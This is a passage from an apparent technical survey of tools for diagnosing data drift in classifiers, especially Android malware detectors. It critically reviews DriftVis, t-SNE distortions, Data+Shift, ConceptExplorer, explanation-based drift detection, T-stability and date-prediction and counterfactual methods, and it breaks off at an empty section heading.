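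However, D_t ignores changes in the mix of familiar clusters. In the two-family example, overall recall falls when the poorly detected family B spreads, but D_t stays at zero if each family forms its own cluster and neither changes internally. Yang and colleagues reason that performance won't drop much on data that the training set already covers, but this is wrong for a classifier that was always bad at one of the clusters. The analyst would have to notice the change in the mix by looking at the picture.

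### Drawing the data with t-SNE

A screen has two dimensions, while a dataset may have thousands of features. DriftVis draws its map with a modified form of t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), a popular method from 2008 that tries to keep near neighbours together. For each point i, t-SNE divides a total score of 1 among all other points j according to their distance d_ij:

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

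The nearest points get most of the score. The width σ_i varies from point to point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity, usually between 5 and 50. The program then calculates similar scores from the points' positions on the screen and moves the points to make the two sets of scores match as closely as it can.

With ordinary t-SNE, old points could jump when new data arrived, and an analyst could not distinguish these jumps from drift. DriftVis adds two constraints to prevent the jumps. One preserves the old points' relative distances to their cluster centres, and the other keeps up to 500 sampled old points close to their previous positions. DriftVis also makes the map easier to read by shortening distances within each cluster before drawing, with the largest reductions in scattered clusters.

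The standard view shows old data as a shaded background and new data as coloured dots. Another view, the density difference, divides the map into small cells and calculates each cell's share of the points in two periods. Cells whose share has risen are red, and those whose share has fallen are blue. If families A and B occupied different parts of the map, this view would show the growth of family B even with a drift degree of zero.

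### What a two-dimensional map can distort

t-SNE gives every point about the same number of neighbours, so it expands dense clusters and contracts sparse ones. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the map showed them at about the same size. They also found that the distances between well-separated clusters may mean nothing. When they sampled 500 random points from a single cloud in 100 dimensions, the map at a perplexity of 2 seemed to show dramatic clusters.

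Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that a map with perfectly separated clusters can come from data with almost no separation. Adding the same constant to all squared distances multiplies the numerator and denominator of the formula above by the same factor, so the scores stay the same. Suppose the squared distances are 1 within clusters and 4 between them, so that points in different clusters are twice as far apart as points in the same cluster. Adding 100 gives 101 and 104, so the distances now differ by only about 1.5%, but t-SNE draws the same map. Separate clusters of old and new apps could therefore reflect either a large change or a very small one.

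t-SNE can also hide outliers, which matters for drift because the first few samples of a new malware family may be outliers. Bergam and colleagues took 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, and found that t-SNE mixed the frauds with the rest. Principal component analysis (PCA), which projects data onto the directions in which they vary most, kept most of the frauds apart. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, nevertheless rate t-SNE as suitable for finding outliers, mainly because it did better than PCA in an earlier user study. These results suggest that whether t-SNE shows outliers depends on the data, so a t-SNE map with no visible outliers is weak evidence that there are none.

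Jeon and colleagues also consider t-SNE suitable for finding clusters but not for comparing their densities or the distances between them, so the density-difference view needs careful reading. Comparing two periods in the same part of one map is safer than comparing two clusters, because the distortion there affects old and new points alike. However, t-SNE spreads out crowded regions, so a real increase may appear as a larger patch instead of a deeper red.

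A map can look the same every time and still be wrong. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters and outliers can change from run to run on some datasets, while on others the map is extremely stable but mostly shows noise. DriftVis's maps are stable partly by design, so their stability is not evidence that the clusters are real.

Such warnings have had limited effect. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 visual-analytics papers and found that 75 used t-SNE, often for tasks it doesn't suit. More than 40% of the 136 gave no reason for their choice of method. The team also interviewed 12 practitioners, five of whom had trouble choosing a final map because the results varied so much with the settings. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that researchers often use such maps both to explore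 and to confirm what they already believe, which can bias how they read them.

*HiGraph* (2025), which presents a dataset of Android apps for malware research, describes a t-SNE map coloured by year as "direct visual evidence" of drift. Chow and colleagues are more careful and expect only "surface-level intuitions" from their own maps of malware families. HiGraph and *LAMDA* (2025), another Android dataset, also measure how much each feature's distribution changed from year to year. These measurements don't depend on the map and are better evidence that the data changed.

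Some newer tools avoid t-SNE. *dashi* (2026), a software library for examining shifts in clinical data, uses PCA and related methods to reduce the data to at most three dimensions. Its developers accept losing some information to keep the plots readable. A change mainly in the discarded dimensions would not show up.

### Testing DriftVis

Yang and colleagues tested the drift degree on two artificial streams of 5 million points, each with 99 planted drifts. In one stream the average of the data changed, and in the other the spread. They compared DriftVis with three other detectors and averaged the counts over ten runs:

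| | Detected in time | Detected late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriftVis, change in average | 97.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Best other result, change in average | 75.5 | 12.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| DriftVis, change in spread | 77.5 | 14.9 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Best other result, change in spread | 75.7 | 18.0 | 5.3 | 6.0 |

The best other result in each column may come from a different detector. DriftVis was clearly better when the average changed, but had little or no advantage when the spread changed. The researchers suggest that the energy distance responds mainly to averages. The experiment tested only detection, and no analyst had to find out what had changed. The data had just two dimensions, so no projection was needed.

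The evidence for diagnosis consists of two case studies. In the first, a weather expert used DriftVis to update a model that predicts rain at a US air base from eight measurements, such as temperature and air pressure. The model was first trained on data from the summer of 1949. By mid-September the drift degree had risen to 0.2, and the map showed new points with lower temperatures at the edge of the summer cluster. More clusters appeared in autumn and winter. The expert merged two winter clusters because both had low temperatures and high pressure. In April, the expert corrected a false alarm caused by bad clustering.

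Each time the expert wanted to update the model, she selected points on the map and trained a small model on them. DriftVis combined these small models into an ensemble, which predicts by a weighted vote. Yang and colleagues then compared three versions of the ensemble on test data from five years, each running from June to May:

| Last update | 1949–50 | 1950–51 | 1951–52 | 1952–53 | 1953–54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
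| June 1950 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| September 1950 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| September 1952 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The last version is the most accurate in every year, including the first, which came before any of the changes that the later updates were meant to address. Some of the improvement may therefore come simply from more training data. The main cause of the early drift was also clear from the start, because the model was trained only on summer days and then used in autumn.

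In the second case study, the task was to sort 7,926 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, into ten topics. The first model, trained on papers from 2000 to 2003, had an accuracy of 0.75. By 2007, three new clusters had appeared. The machine-learning researcher using DriftVis trained a small model on each cluster and combined these with the first model, which raised accuracy on papers from 2004–2007 from 0.73 to 0.75. On papers from 2012–2015, the updated ensemble's accuracy was only 0.58. The drift degree reached 0.14 in 2015, although no new cluster had formed. In the density-difference view, the researcher found that three regions of one cluster had become denser. The papers in these regions were about deep neural networks, variational inference (a way of approximating probabilities) and tensors (tables of numbers with more than two dimensions).

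He attributed the first of these to AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, and variational inference to a model published in 2013. Both explanations are plausible, but they came from his knowledge of the field, and he had expected a drift in those years. Someone who didn't know the history might have found the same three regions without being able to explain them.

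After he trained an additional model on papers from the whole cluster, accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.74. This large improvement doesn't confirm the diagnosis, because training on the same recent papers could have raised accuracy even if AlexNet had nothing to do with the change. The result also doesn't distinguish the effects of the three regions, because he used the whole cluster. A useful comparison would have been a model trained on an equally large random sample of recent papers. The drift degree also fell, from 0.14 to 0.08, but it measures the distance to the training data, so adding recent papers to that data would be expected to lower it.

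The topic labels came mainly from a statistical analysis of the papers' own text, so conditional shift was unlikely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that DriftVis detects only changes in P(X), so it would have missed any conditional shift.

Speed is another limitation. With 1,500 past time points, DriftVis took about five seconds on a desktop computer to process a new one. Hourly data would reach that number in about nine weeks. Chow and colleagues object that the method requires a lot of computation and is difficult to scale. The delay hardly matters in an analysis done after the fact, but the size of the data may. A Gaussian mixture is designed for continuous measurements, while Drebin has thousands of yes/no features. For the NeurIPS papers, the researchers first compressed 5,000 word frequencies into ten numbers, each a weighted combination of words. If malware data were compressed in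 a similar way, an analyst would have to trace the combinations back to a particular permission or web address.

### Looking at features one by one

*Data+Shift* avoids the problems of a map by showing each feature separately. Palmeiro, Malveiro and colleagues (2022) designed it for data scientists at Feedzai, a company that detects financial fraud. The tool's main view is a table with a row for each feature and a column for each date, in which darker colours indicate stronger evidence of drift.

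To fill in the table, the program makes a histogram of every feature over a stable reference period. It also takes many short windows from that period and measures how far each one differs from the full histogram, to see how much variation is normal. It then compares each new day with the reference histogram and calculates a p-value from how unusual the difference is. With many features, some will look unusual by chance, so the program adjusts the p-values for the number of tests.

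An analyst can then select a feature and see the fields it was computed from and the features computed from it. If a customer's average spending has shifted, for example, the analyst can check whether the recorded purchase amounts shifted too. This is similar to tracing a shift through the pipeline maps that Leest and colleagues propose. The four data scientists whom Palmeiro and colleagues interviewed also use the timing of a shift as a clue, because technical faults often cause sudden changes while customers' behaviour changes gradually. This is only a rule of thumb, since a new law or a sale can change behaviour overnight.

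One of the four tried the finished tool for 45 minutes on fraud data he already knew. He noticed that five features had alarms from the first day and suspected a data-quality problem, though the paper doesn't report whether he was right. He estimated that work taking about 20 minutes with Data+Shift could take up to an hour without it. This estimate is one colleague's impression after one session, and Palmeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the tool lacks formal user testing.

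He also pointed out that inspecting features one at a time can miss changes in how they relate. Suppose half of all orders come from new customers and, independently, half go abroad. If later all new customers' orders go abroad and no others do, both histograms stay the same, and a classifier that relies on the combination could fail without any alarm.

Even when Data+Shift finds the right feature, someone has to look at the records. For images, *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data* (2021) proposes an interface that uses a shift-detection score to guide people to a region of the data and shows them training and test images from that region side by side. An analyst could probably recognise a moved camera quickly from this display.

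### Comparing several data sources

ConceptExplorer looks for drift in a model's errors instead of its inputs. It therefore needs labels, but it can react to conditional shift, which DriftVis cannot detect. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ConceptExplorer*, train prediction models on several related data sources, update them as data arrive, and calculate a drift level for each source:

r = (p + s − p_min) / s_min

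Here p is the error rate over a recent window, such as the last 500 records, and s = √(p(1−p)/500) is its standard error, which measures how much p varies by chance. The other two values are the minimums of p and s since the last drift. A drift level of 2 triggers a warning, and a level of 3 counts as drift. If the lowest error rate was 10%, a rise to 12% gives a drift level of about 2.6, and a rise to 13% gives about 3.4.

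The tool also learns how drifts in one source usually relate to those in the others, and marks any that don't fit. This can help narrow down the cause, since an event that affects only one source is more likely to be local. The analyst can then compare two periods in a matrix that shows how combinations of features relate to the label.

In a case study on air pollution in Beijing, data from one of four monitoring sites drifted differently from the other three. Nearly all its later readings were labelled "polluted", and weather records showed a sandstorm. But the other sites recorded the same storm, so the storm alone can't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that a different pollutant had been dominant at that site before the storm.

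In a study of film ratings, visual inspection narrowed a large dataset to a single film. The task was to predict whether a film's average rating would rise within a week, using ratings from three sources. For the early summer of 2014, the matrix showed falling ratings among new releases, expensive films and action films. The researchers examined the records for films with all three characteristics and found *Transformers: Age of Extinction*, a result anyone could check. They interpreted the falling ratings as a sign that the film had disappointed high expectations.

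The third case concerned spending in an online game. Players on one server seemed to react less to special events than players on two others. An expert who had managed the game explained that players on older servers are more loyal and more enthusiastic about events. This supported the researchers' reading of the plots, but the explanation again came from outside the data.

Because ConceptExplorer relies on rising error rates, it can miss changes that don't make predictions worse. During the sandstorm, almost every reading had the same label, so prediction became easy and accuracy rose to 100%. The drift level can also stay low when a relationship changes so slowly that the regularly updated models keep up with it. Wang and colleagues therefore added a plot of the models' internal parameters, which may still show these gradual changes.

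## Following a classifier's explanations over time

ConceptExplorer's plot of a model's internal parameters helps only people who know what the parameters mean. Feature attributions are easier to read because each score belongs to a named feature, such as a permission or a web address. An analyst who calculates them each month can see which features gain or lose influence on the predictions.

### Attributions when features interact

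Demšar and Bosnić's drift detector uses the interactions-based method for explanation (IME). *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) presents the theory behind IME and a fast way to calculate it. IME needs only a classifier's outputs for chosen inputs, so it works with any kind of classifier. It explains why a prediction differs from the average prediction. For example, a model might give a woman in third class on the Titanic a 67% chance of survival, against 32% for passengers in general. IME divides this 35-point difference among her sex, age and ticket class.

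The simplest way to score a feature is to hide its value and see how much the prediction changes, but this fails for either/or rules. Suppose a rule outputs 1 if at least one of two features is 1, and both are. Hiding either one leaves the output at 1 because of the other, so both would score zero even though they alone determine the output. A malware classifier could have the same problem if it flags any app that can either send text messages or download further code. For an app that can do both, hiding one feature at a time would not reveal why the classifier flagged it.

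IME therefore calculates Δ(S) for every subset S of the features. Δ(S) is the average prediction when the features in S keep their actual values and the others vary, minus the average when all of them vary. In the either/or example, three of the four possible inputs give 1, so the overall average is 3/4. Knowing that either feature is 1 makes the answer certain, so Δ is 1/4 for the first feature, for the second and for both together. A feature's score is its Shapley value, the average amount it adds to Δ over all the orders in which the features can be added to S. Here the feature added first contributes 1/4 and the other contributes nothing, so each scores 1/8.

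Thirty features have over a billion subsets, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate the scores by sampling. To score one feature, the program picks a random order of the features and a random value for each. Features earlier in the order than the one being scored get their actual values, and later ones keep their random values. The classifier then makes two predictions, one with the actual value of the scored feature and one with its random value. The average difference over many samples approximates the exact score, and the classifier never has to be retrained.

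*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended this approach into a framework that covers several other explanation methods. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), now a very common attribution method, developed from that work.

### From explanations to alarms

Demšar, Bosnić and Kononenko (2014), in *Visualization and Concept Drift Detection Using Explanations of Incremental Models*, tested an early version of the detector. The classifier learns from each labelled example as it arrives and forgets the oldest ones when it reaches a maximum size. After every g examples, the program does the following:

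1. It explains the whole model with a list of numbers, one for the average contribution of each feature value, such as "red" or "small".
2. It calculates the average cosine distance between this explanation and the earlier ones it has stored.
3. It passes that average to the Page-Hinkley test, which decides whether the distance has risen significantly.
4. If the test raises an alarm, the program rebuilds the classifier from the latest g examples and deletes the stored explanations.

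A model's explanation should stay the same as long as the model does, so an unusual explanation suggests that the model has changed, and probably the data too.

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, treated as vectors. If two contributions change from (0.4, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.2), the distance is 0 because their proportions are the same. If they change to (0.1, 0.4) instead, it is about 0.53. Demšar and colleagues chose this measure because they considered an explanation's direction more important than its size. The detector therefore misses a change that strengthens or weakens all contributions by the same factor.

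The Page-Hinkley test, from signal processing, keeps a running sum. Each new value adds the amount by which it exceeds the average so far, minus a small allowance δ. The test raises an alarm when the sum is more than λ above its lowest point. Suppose the distances have averaged 0.1 for a long time and then jump to 0.3. With δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, each new explanation adds about 0.15, so the fourth one triggers the alarm. If the program explains the model every 100 examples, the alarm comes 300 to 400 examples after the jump. More frequent explanations would shorten the delay but take more computing time.

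### Tests on STAGGER and SEA

The researchers tested the detector on two artificial datasets with known changes. STAGGER consists of 4,500 geometric figures described by size, colour and shape, with three possible values each. Three rules take turns in deciding which figures are positive. The last column of this table counts how many of the 27 possible figures get a different label when the rule changes:

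| Examples | Positive if | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–749 | small and red | – |
| 750–1,799 | green or square | 16 of 27 |
| 1,800–3,599 | medium or large | 13 of 27 |
| 3,600–4,500 | small and red | 21 of 27 |

The detector found all three changes without false alarms, but noticeably later than a detector that monitors the error rate. It took especially long to find the last change, possibly because that change was the most gradual, mixing the old and new rules over 150 examples instead of 50. Demšar and colleagues link the delays to the size of the changes, but the last change reversed the most labels.

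After the change to the third rule, the plotted contributions showed that medium and large both counted in favour of a positive label and that shape had almost no influence. The researchers compared the explanations for the same medium-sized blue circle at examples 1,500 and 2,350. The contributions were completely different, because the circle was negative under the second rule and positive under the third.

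SEA is harder. Each of its 60,000 points has three features, x1, x2 and x3, with values between 0 and 10, and a point is positive if x2 + x3 ≤ β. The threshold β is 8 in the first block of data, then 9, 7 and 9.5 in the next three. x1 is irrelevant, and 10% of the labels are noise. If the points are evenly spread, the three changes in β reverse only about 8.5%, 16% and 21% of the labels.

The error-based detector found all three changes. The explanation-based detector gave false alarms with some settings and detected nothing with others. Demšar and colleagues attributed this to the small size of the changes. Cosine distance may also have contributed, since a new threshold changes how often the answer is positive while x2 and x3 keep the same kind of influence.

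The plots were still informative. Low values of x2 and x3 raised the chance of a positive prediction, high values lowered it, and the contributions of x1 were close to zero. An analyst could have worked out the general form of the rule from this. Even without a correct alarm, the contributions partly followed the changes, because the classifier kept forgetting old examples.

Demšar and colleagues concluded that their method was not a viable alternative to existing detectors. They also warned that the explanations describe the model and reflect the data only if the model is good. This is a particular problem just after a drift, when the analyst most wants an explanation and the model is often at its worst.

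Demšar and Bosnić developed the method further in *Detecting concept drift in data streams using model explanation* (2018), which describes a detector that tracks how much the explanations change. The paper reports better results than baseline methods in detection, accuracy, robustness and sensitivity. The computer science faculty of the University of Ljubljana (FRI, 2017) described tests of several distance measures on a new generator of artificial data in its announcement of a talk by Demšar. Researchers can count missed changes exactly with artificial data, but they learn little about whether an analyst could make sense of the plots for thousands of malware features.

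*Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* uses drift detection to find outdated attributions so that a program can recalculate them, rather than using attributions to investigate drift.

Chow and colleagues object that Demšar and Bosnić's method depends on tuning and can't distinguish types of drift. The 2014 results support the first objection. Demšar and colleagues themselves say that choosing the model's maximum size, the interval between explanations and the alarm threshold requires prior knowledge of the data. Tuning matters less after the fact, because an analyst can plot the explanations without an alarm threshold and try several intervals.

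The second objection, that different kinds of drift can produce the same explanations, is more serious for diagnosis. Suppose the rule stays "small and red", but from some point on only small figures arrive, which is covariate shift. Size no longer separates positive from negative figures, so a classifier retrained on the new data relies on colour alone. The retrained classifier would also rely on colour alone after a conditional shift in which figures of all sizes kept arriving but the rule changed to "red". The analyst has to look at the data to tell the two cases apart.

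### Temporal feature stability

With a fixed classifier, an analyst can rule out retraining as a reason for changed attributions. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, do this for a linear malware classifier. Their measure, temporal feature stability or T-stability, is

δ_j = w_j × m_j

where w_j is the weight of feature j. To find m_j, they calculate the share of malware with that feature in each month, draw the best-fitting straight line through these shares, and take its slope. The average malware score is a constant plus the sum of all weights times shares, so the δ values add up to roughly the monthly change in that average.

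A negative δ means a feature is making malware look more like goodware. This happens when a feature with a negative weight spreads among malware, or when one with a positive weight becomes rarer.

Angioni and colleagues used the TESSERACT dataset, which has 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. They trained Drebin on the apps from 2014 and tested it on the other two years. The average score of goodware hardly changed. The average score of malware fell steadily and was below zero after ten months, which means that the average malicious app now looked benign to the classifier. They then calculated δ from the 2014 data and found that roughly 100 of 465,608 features accounted for most of the decline. Some examples:

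| Feature | Weight | Monthly change in share of malware | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the address www.google.com | −0.437 | +4.9 points | −0.0213 |
| Offers to display content for other apps | −0.462 | +2.2 points | −0.0102 |
| Reacts when the user installs an app | +0.703 | −3.2 points | −0.0224 |
| Reacts when the user unlocks the phone | +0.803 | −2.6 points | −0.0212 |
| Uses the old encryption method DES | +0.489 | −1.8 points | −0.0089 |

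Angioni and colleagues suggest that malware writers were adding harmless-looking features and dropping suspicious ones to avoid detection. This is plausible, but a change in the mix of malware families could produce the same numbers. One feature on their list, a full-screen advertisement from the RevMob library, became more common in malware by 1.8 points a month. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), which uses apps from the same repository, reports 296 malicious apps of the RevMob family in 2013 and 2,391 in 2014. If that family was growing, the feature would have spread without any malware writer changing code.

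Some changes may also be simple renaming. Several declining features are screens with "feiwo" in their names, and so is one rising feature. Calculating δ separately for each family would help distinguish these explanations.

Another limitation is that δ measures scores, and a lower score does not always mean a missed app. If the average malware score falls from 5 to 3, the classifier may still catch everything. A smaller fall can cause more misses if many apps already scored close to zero.

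#### Limiting the weights of unstable features

Angioni and colleagues also used δ to build a classifier that should age more slowly. Their SVM-CB (support vector machine with custom bounds) limits the weights of the 100 features with the most negative δ. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps, and if a step pushes any of these 100 weights beyond a limit r, the program sets it back to that limit. With r = 0.2, for example, the feature for reacting to newly installed apps would lower the average malware score by at most 0.0064 a month instead of 0.0224.

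Ordinary Drebin's recall started at 76.4%, fell to 28.8% in month 16 and recovered to 45.3% in month 21. With r = 0.2, recall started below 70% but mostly stayed between 50% and 60%, before dropping to 35.8% in month 22. With r = 0.8, it fell from 69.4% to 43.2% over the same 22 months. The limits lowered recall somewhat at first and helped most in the middle of the test period. The researchers also compared how well the classifiers separated malware from goodware when at most 5% of goodware was flagged. Drebin was best at first but fell behind both versions of SVM-CB at around month 10, so the new classifiers' higher recall didn't come only from flagging more apps.

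This is some evidence that the 100 features contributed to the decline, but two comparisons are missing. One is with a classifier that has limits on 100 other features whose weights are equally large, which would show whether δ had picked the right features or whether any limit on large weights helps. The other is with a classifier trained by the same procedure without limits, since SVM-CB's training may differ from ordinary Drebin's in other ways. *Data Drift in Android Malware Detection* (2025) also attributes the drift to particular groups of features, but finds that removing highly variable features is not enough for good performance. An unstable feature can still carry information that the classifier needs.

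Angioni and colleagues note that δ depends on a classifier trained on one dataset, and that showing why these features cause the decline would require more study of Android malware itself.

### Attributions over twelve years of Android apps

*LAMDA* covers a much longer period, with 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. Its malware belongs to 1,380 families, though more than 150,000 samples have no family label. For each month, the researchers calculated SHAP values for 100 apps and listed the 100 most important features. They compared consecutive lists by their Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of all distinct features on the two lists that appear on only one of them.

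The distance was usually close to 0.9, which means that only about 18 of the 100 most important features were still on the list a month later. Two random lists of 100 features would share about two, since the dataset has 4,561 features. In an older dataset, API Graph, the distances gradually declined between 2013 and 2018. The researchers conclude that LAMDA makes models' behavior much more volatile.

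A distance of 0.9 is hard to interpret without knowing how much the lists vary by chance. With only 100 apps a month, a few apps from an unusual family can put many features on the list, and features near the bottom may have such small scores that they easily change places. Two samples from the same month would also produce different lists, and only distance beyond the gap between those two lists would be a sign of drift.

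The distance also does not seem to rise as performance falls. LAMDA's classifiers got much worse between 2016 and 2017, but the distance dropped sharply around September 2017, meaning the explanations were unusually stable. One possible reason is that a single family had become common. In McNdroid, the Dnotua family grew from 35 apps in 2016 to 3,547 in 2017. Many similar apps would produce similar explanations from month to month, even if the classifier missed most of them.

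LAMDA mentions retraining, changes in the data and attacks as possible reasons why explanations change. Its description of the measurement does not state whether the model was retrained between months, so it is difficult to tell which of these reasons applies.

McNdroid, by an overlapping team, has a clearer design. Kamol and colleagues trained classifiers on apps from 2013 and tested them on later years. They described each of 858,859 apps in three ways: by its files, by its behaviour in a sandbox, and by a graph of which functions in the program call which others. They then added up the absolute SHAP values within groups of features and calculated each group's share of the total. For the call graphs, the shares changed considerably:

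| Feature group | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the phone's telephony functions | 14.3% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Calls that display web pages | 7.8% | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| Statistics on the graph's structure | 5.4% | 7.9% | 15.5% |

The file-based features were steadier. Web addresses, for example, had 24.4% of the total in 2014 and 22.9% in 2018–2025.

For a classifier trained only on 2013 data, a larger share for the structural features means only that they had more influence on its predictions, which were often wrong. It doesn't show that the structure of a program became a better sign of malware than its telephony calls. XGBoost, one of the best classifiers for call graphs, had an F1 score of 92.1% in 2014 but only 27.1% in 2018–2025. The growing influence of the structural features may have caused some of the errors. The shares also have to add up to 100%, so if telephony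 calls become rarer, the share of the other groups rises.

In another experiment, Kamol and colleagues tested the usefulness of each type of description more directly by withholding one type at a time from classifiers trained on all three. F1 collapsed in nearly all years when they withheld the file-based features. Withholding the sandbox features slightly improved F1 in several years, although those features had influenced the predictions.

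### Why an explanation changes

Retraining can change an explanation even if the rule behind the data stays the same. Suppose two features always occur together, so that both are 1 or both are 0. Four different classifiers then give the same answer for every real app, but IME explains them differently. For an app with both features, the scores are:

| Classifier's rule | First feature | Second feature |
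|---|---|---|
| First feature is present | 1/2 | 0 |
| Second feature is present | 0 | 1/2 |
| At least one is present | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Both are present | 3/8 | 3/8 |

A slightly different training sample could switch the classifier from the first rule to the second. The cosine distance between the two rules' explanations is 1, the largest possible when no contribution is negative, even though no real prediction has changed. Android apps have many features that occur together, because an app that includes an advertising library also gets the library's addresses, permissions and screens.

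The scores in the table were calculated by varying each feature independently, which includes apps with only one of the two features. A method could instead consider only combinations that occur in real data. Knowing the second feature would then reveal the first, so under the first rule each would score 1/4, even though the classifier ignores the second. *The Explanation Game* warns that SHAP's formulation may give substantial scores to features that play no role in the model. When scores are based only on real combinations, a classifier's explanation can change if the two features stop occurring together, even if the classifier stays the same.

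Explanations can also stay the same while the correct answers change. In STAGGER, suppose the engineers stop training after the classifier has learned "green or square", and the rule then changes to "medium or large". If all figures are equally common, the classifier is now wrong about 13 of the 27 possible figures, or 48%. Its explanation of a medium-sized blue circle is the same as before, because an attribution depends only on the classifier and its inputs. Following a fixed classifier's attributions therefore can't reveal a pure conditional shift.

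In a linear classifier, an analyst can separate the effect of new inputs from the effect of retraining. Suppose 20% of last year's malware had a certain feature with a weight of 1.2, and this year 50% has it but the retrained classifier gives it a weight of 0.4. The feature's average attribution has fallen only slightly, from 0.24 to 0.20. But if the analyst applies the old classifier to this year's malware, the average is 0.60. The new inputs therefore raised it by 0.36, and retraining lowered it by 0.40.

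The lower weight still has several possible causes. The feature may have become common in goodware, or the classifier may have shifted the weight to another feature that usually occurs with it. The drop may also be chance variation, which the analyst can check by retraining on several random samples from the same period. If the weight varies between 0.4 and 1.2 across these samples, the analyst doesn't need to look for an outside event to explain the drop.

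## Separate models trained to describe the change

Attributions of a deployed classifier show changes only in the features it uses. Researchers therefore train a separate model to describe how the data themselves changed. The simplest kind predicts when a sample was collected.

### Predicting the date

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, start from the definition of drift as a dependence between data and arrival time. For any region A of the data and any time window W, Bayes' theorem gives:

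P(X in A | T in W) = P(X in A) / P(T in W) × P(T in W | X in A)

The left side is the share of samples in window W that lie in region A. The fraction on the right contains only overall frequencies, so all the information about drift is in the last factor, the probability that a sample from A arrived during W. A model that estimates this probability has learned the drift, and an analyst can explain the model with any of the usual methods. If nothing has changed, the inputs don't help predict the date, and the model's estimate is the same for every sample.

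For example, suppose an analyst has 1,000 malicious apps from last year and 1,000 from this year. A permission that Android introduced this year occurs in 600 of the new apps and none of the old ones. An app with this permission must be new. The apps without it are 1,000 old ones and 400 new ones, so the best guess for them is "old". This rule dates 1,600 of the 2,000 apps correctly, or 80%. To measure the feature's permutation importance, the analyst shuffles its values among all the apps. After the shuffle, 30% of the apps in each year have the permission, and accuracy falls to 50%, so the importance is 30 points.

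Suppose the deployed classifier flags every app that can send text messages. This applies to 400 of the old apps and 300 of the new ones, so recall falls from 40% to 30%. But if the two permissions occur independently, the text-message permission has zero importance in the date model. An app without the new permission is more likely to be old whether or not it can send text messages, so shuffling the text-message feature changes none of the date model's predictions. The new permission therefore tops the list although the classifier doesn't use it, and the text-message permission, whose decline reduced detections by a quarter, doesn't appear. A measure based on predicted probabilities would give the text-message permission some importance, but much less than the new one.

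The model needs only dates, but an analyst can add the class label as another input so that the model can also find conditional shift. In the earlier example where two groups of points exchange labels, the model can't predict a point's date from its position alone, but it can when it also has the label.

Hinder and colleagues tested the idea by introducing changes into seven standard datasets. They drew 1,000 samples at a time, altered one to five features from a random moment onwards, and checked whether the altered features ranked above the others. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. With a neural network as the date model, permutation importance scored 0.95 when they set one feature to zero and 0.77 when they set five to zero. When they instead shuffled a feature's later values, which preserves its distribution but breaks its relation to the other features,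 the scores were 0.59 for one feature and 0.51 for five. A random forest scored 0.84 for one shuffled feature, so the result depends a lot on which model the analyst trains.

Even when a ranking is correct, the feature at the top may not be where the change began. In another test, the researchers generated data from random networks of causes and effects and made some features depend on time. Features further down the network then drifted too.

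The method comes closest to a diagnosis when each feature corresponds to a physical part. Hinder and colleagues simulated the pressure sensors of a water network and added two sensor faults at different times. Demand for water varied, so the readings from healthy sensors changed too. The importance scores identified the faulty sensors after some delay, so an engineer would have known which ones to replace.

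### Counterfactuals from the other period

A list of the features that changed does not show how they changed. Hinder and colleagues imagine a zoo webcam pointed at an enclosure where grey foxes replace red ones. An importance score might mark the fox in an old picture as relevant, but this could mean that the foxes are now a different colour or that they are gone. A counterfactual explanation shows what a sample might have looked like if it had come from the other period. Here, that is the same picture with a grey fox.

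Hinder and Hammer (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift*, describe how a program can choose which samples to show. It first calculates how clearly each sample x belongs to one of n periods:

i(x) = 1 − H(x) / log n

H(x) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the date model's probabilities for x. With two periods, i is 0 if the model gives each a probability of 50%, about 0.53 for 90% and 10%, and 1 if the model is certain. The program multiplies i by how common such samples are, so that a single unusual sample doesn't count as typical, and uses clustering to find representative examples. It then pairs each example with a similar real sample from another period, minimizing the total distance between paired samples.

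In a later test by Hinder and colleagues, the handwritten digits 7, 8 and 4 replaced 1, 3 and 4. The program correctly left out the 4s and tended to pair 1 with 7 and 3 with 8. In a test with photographs, grey foxes replaced red ones while dogs, cats, hamsters and wolves stayed. The counterfactuals changed the foxes' fur and mostly kept their posture. However, the image generator had learned to draw the animal classes, and the researchers doubt that the method would work as well for changes that don't match what the generator has learned.

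The pairs can also suggest a history that never happened. A 1 is paired with a 7 because the digits look alike, even though neither turned into the other. Similarly, if one malware family dies out and an unrelated family appears, the program will still pair their apps, and an analyst might conclude that the first family evolved into the second. The analyst would need evidence such as shared code to tell evolution from replacement.

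### Group counterfactuals

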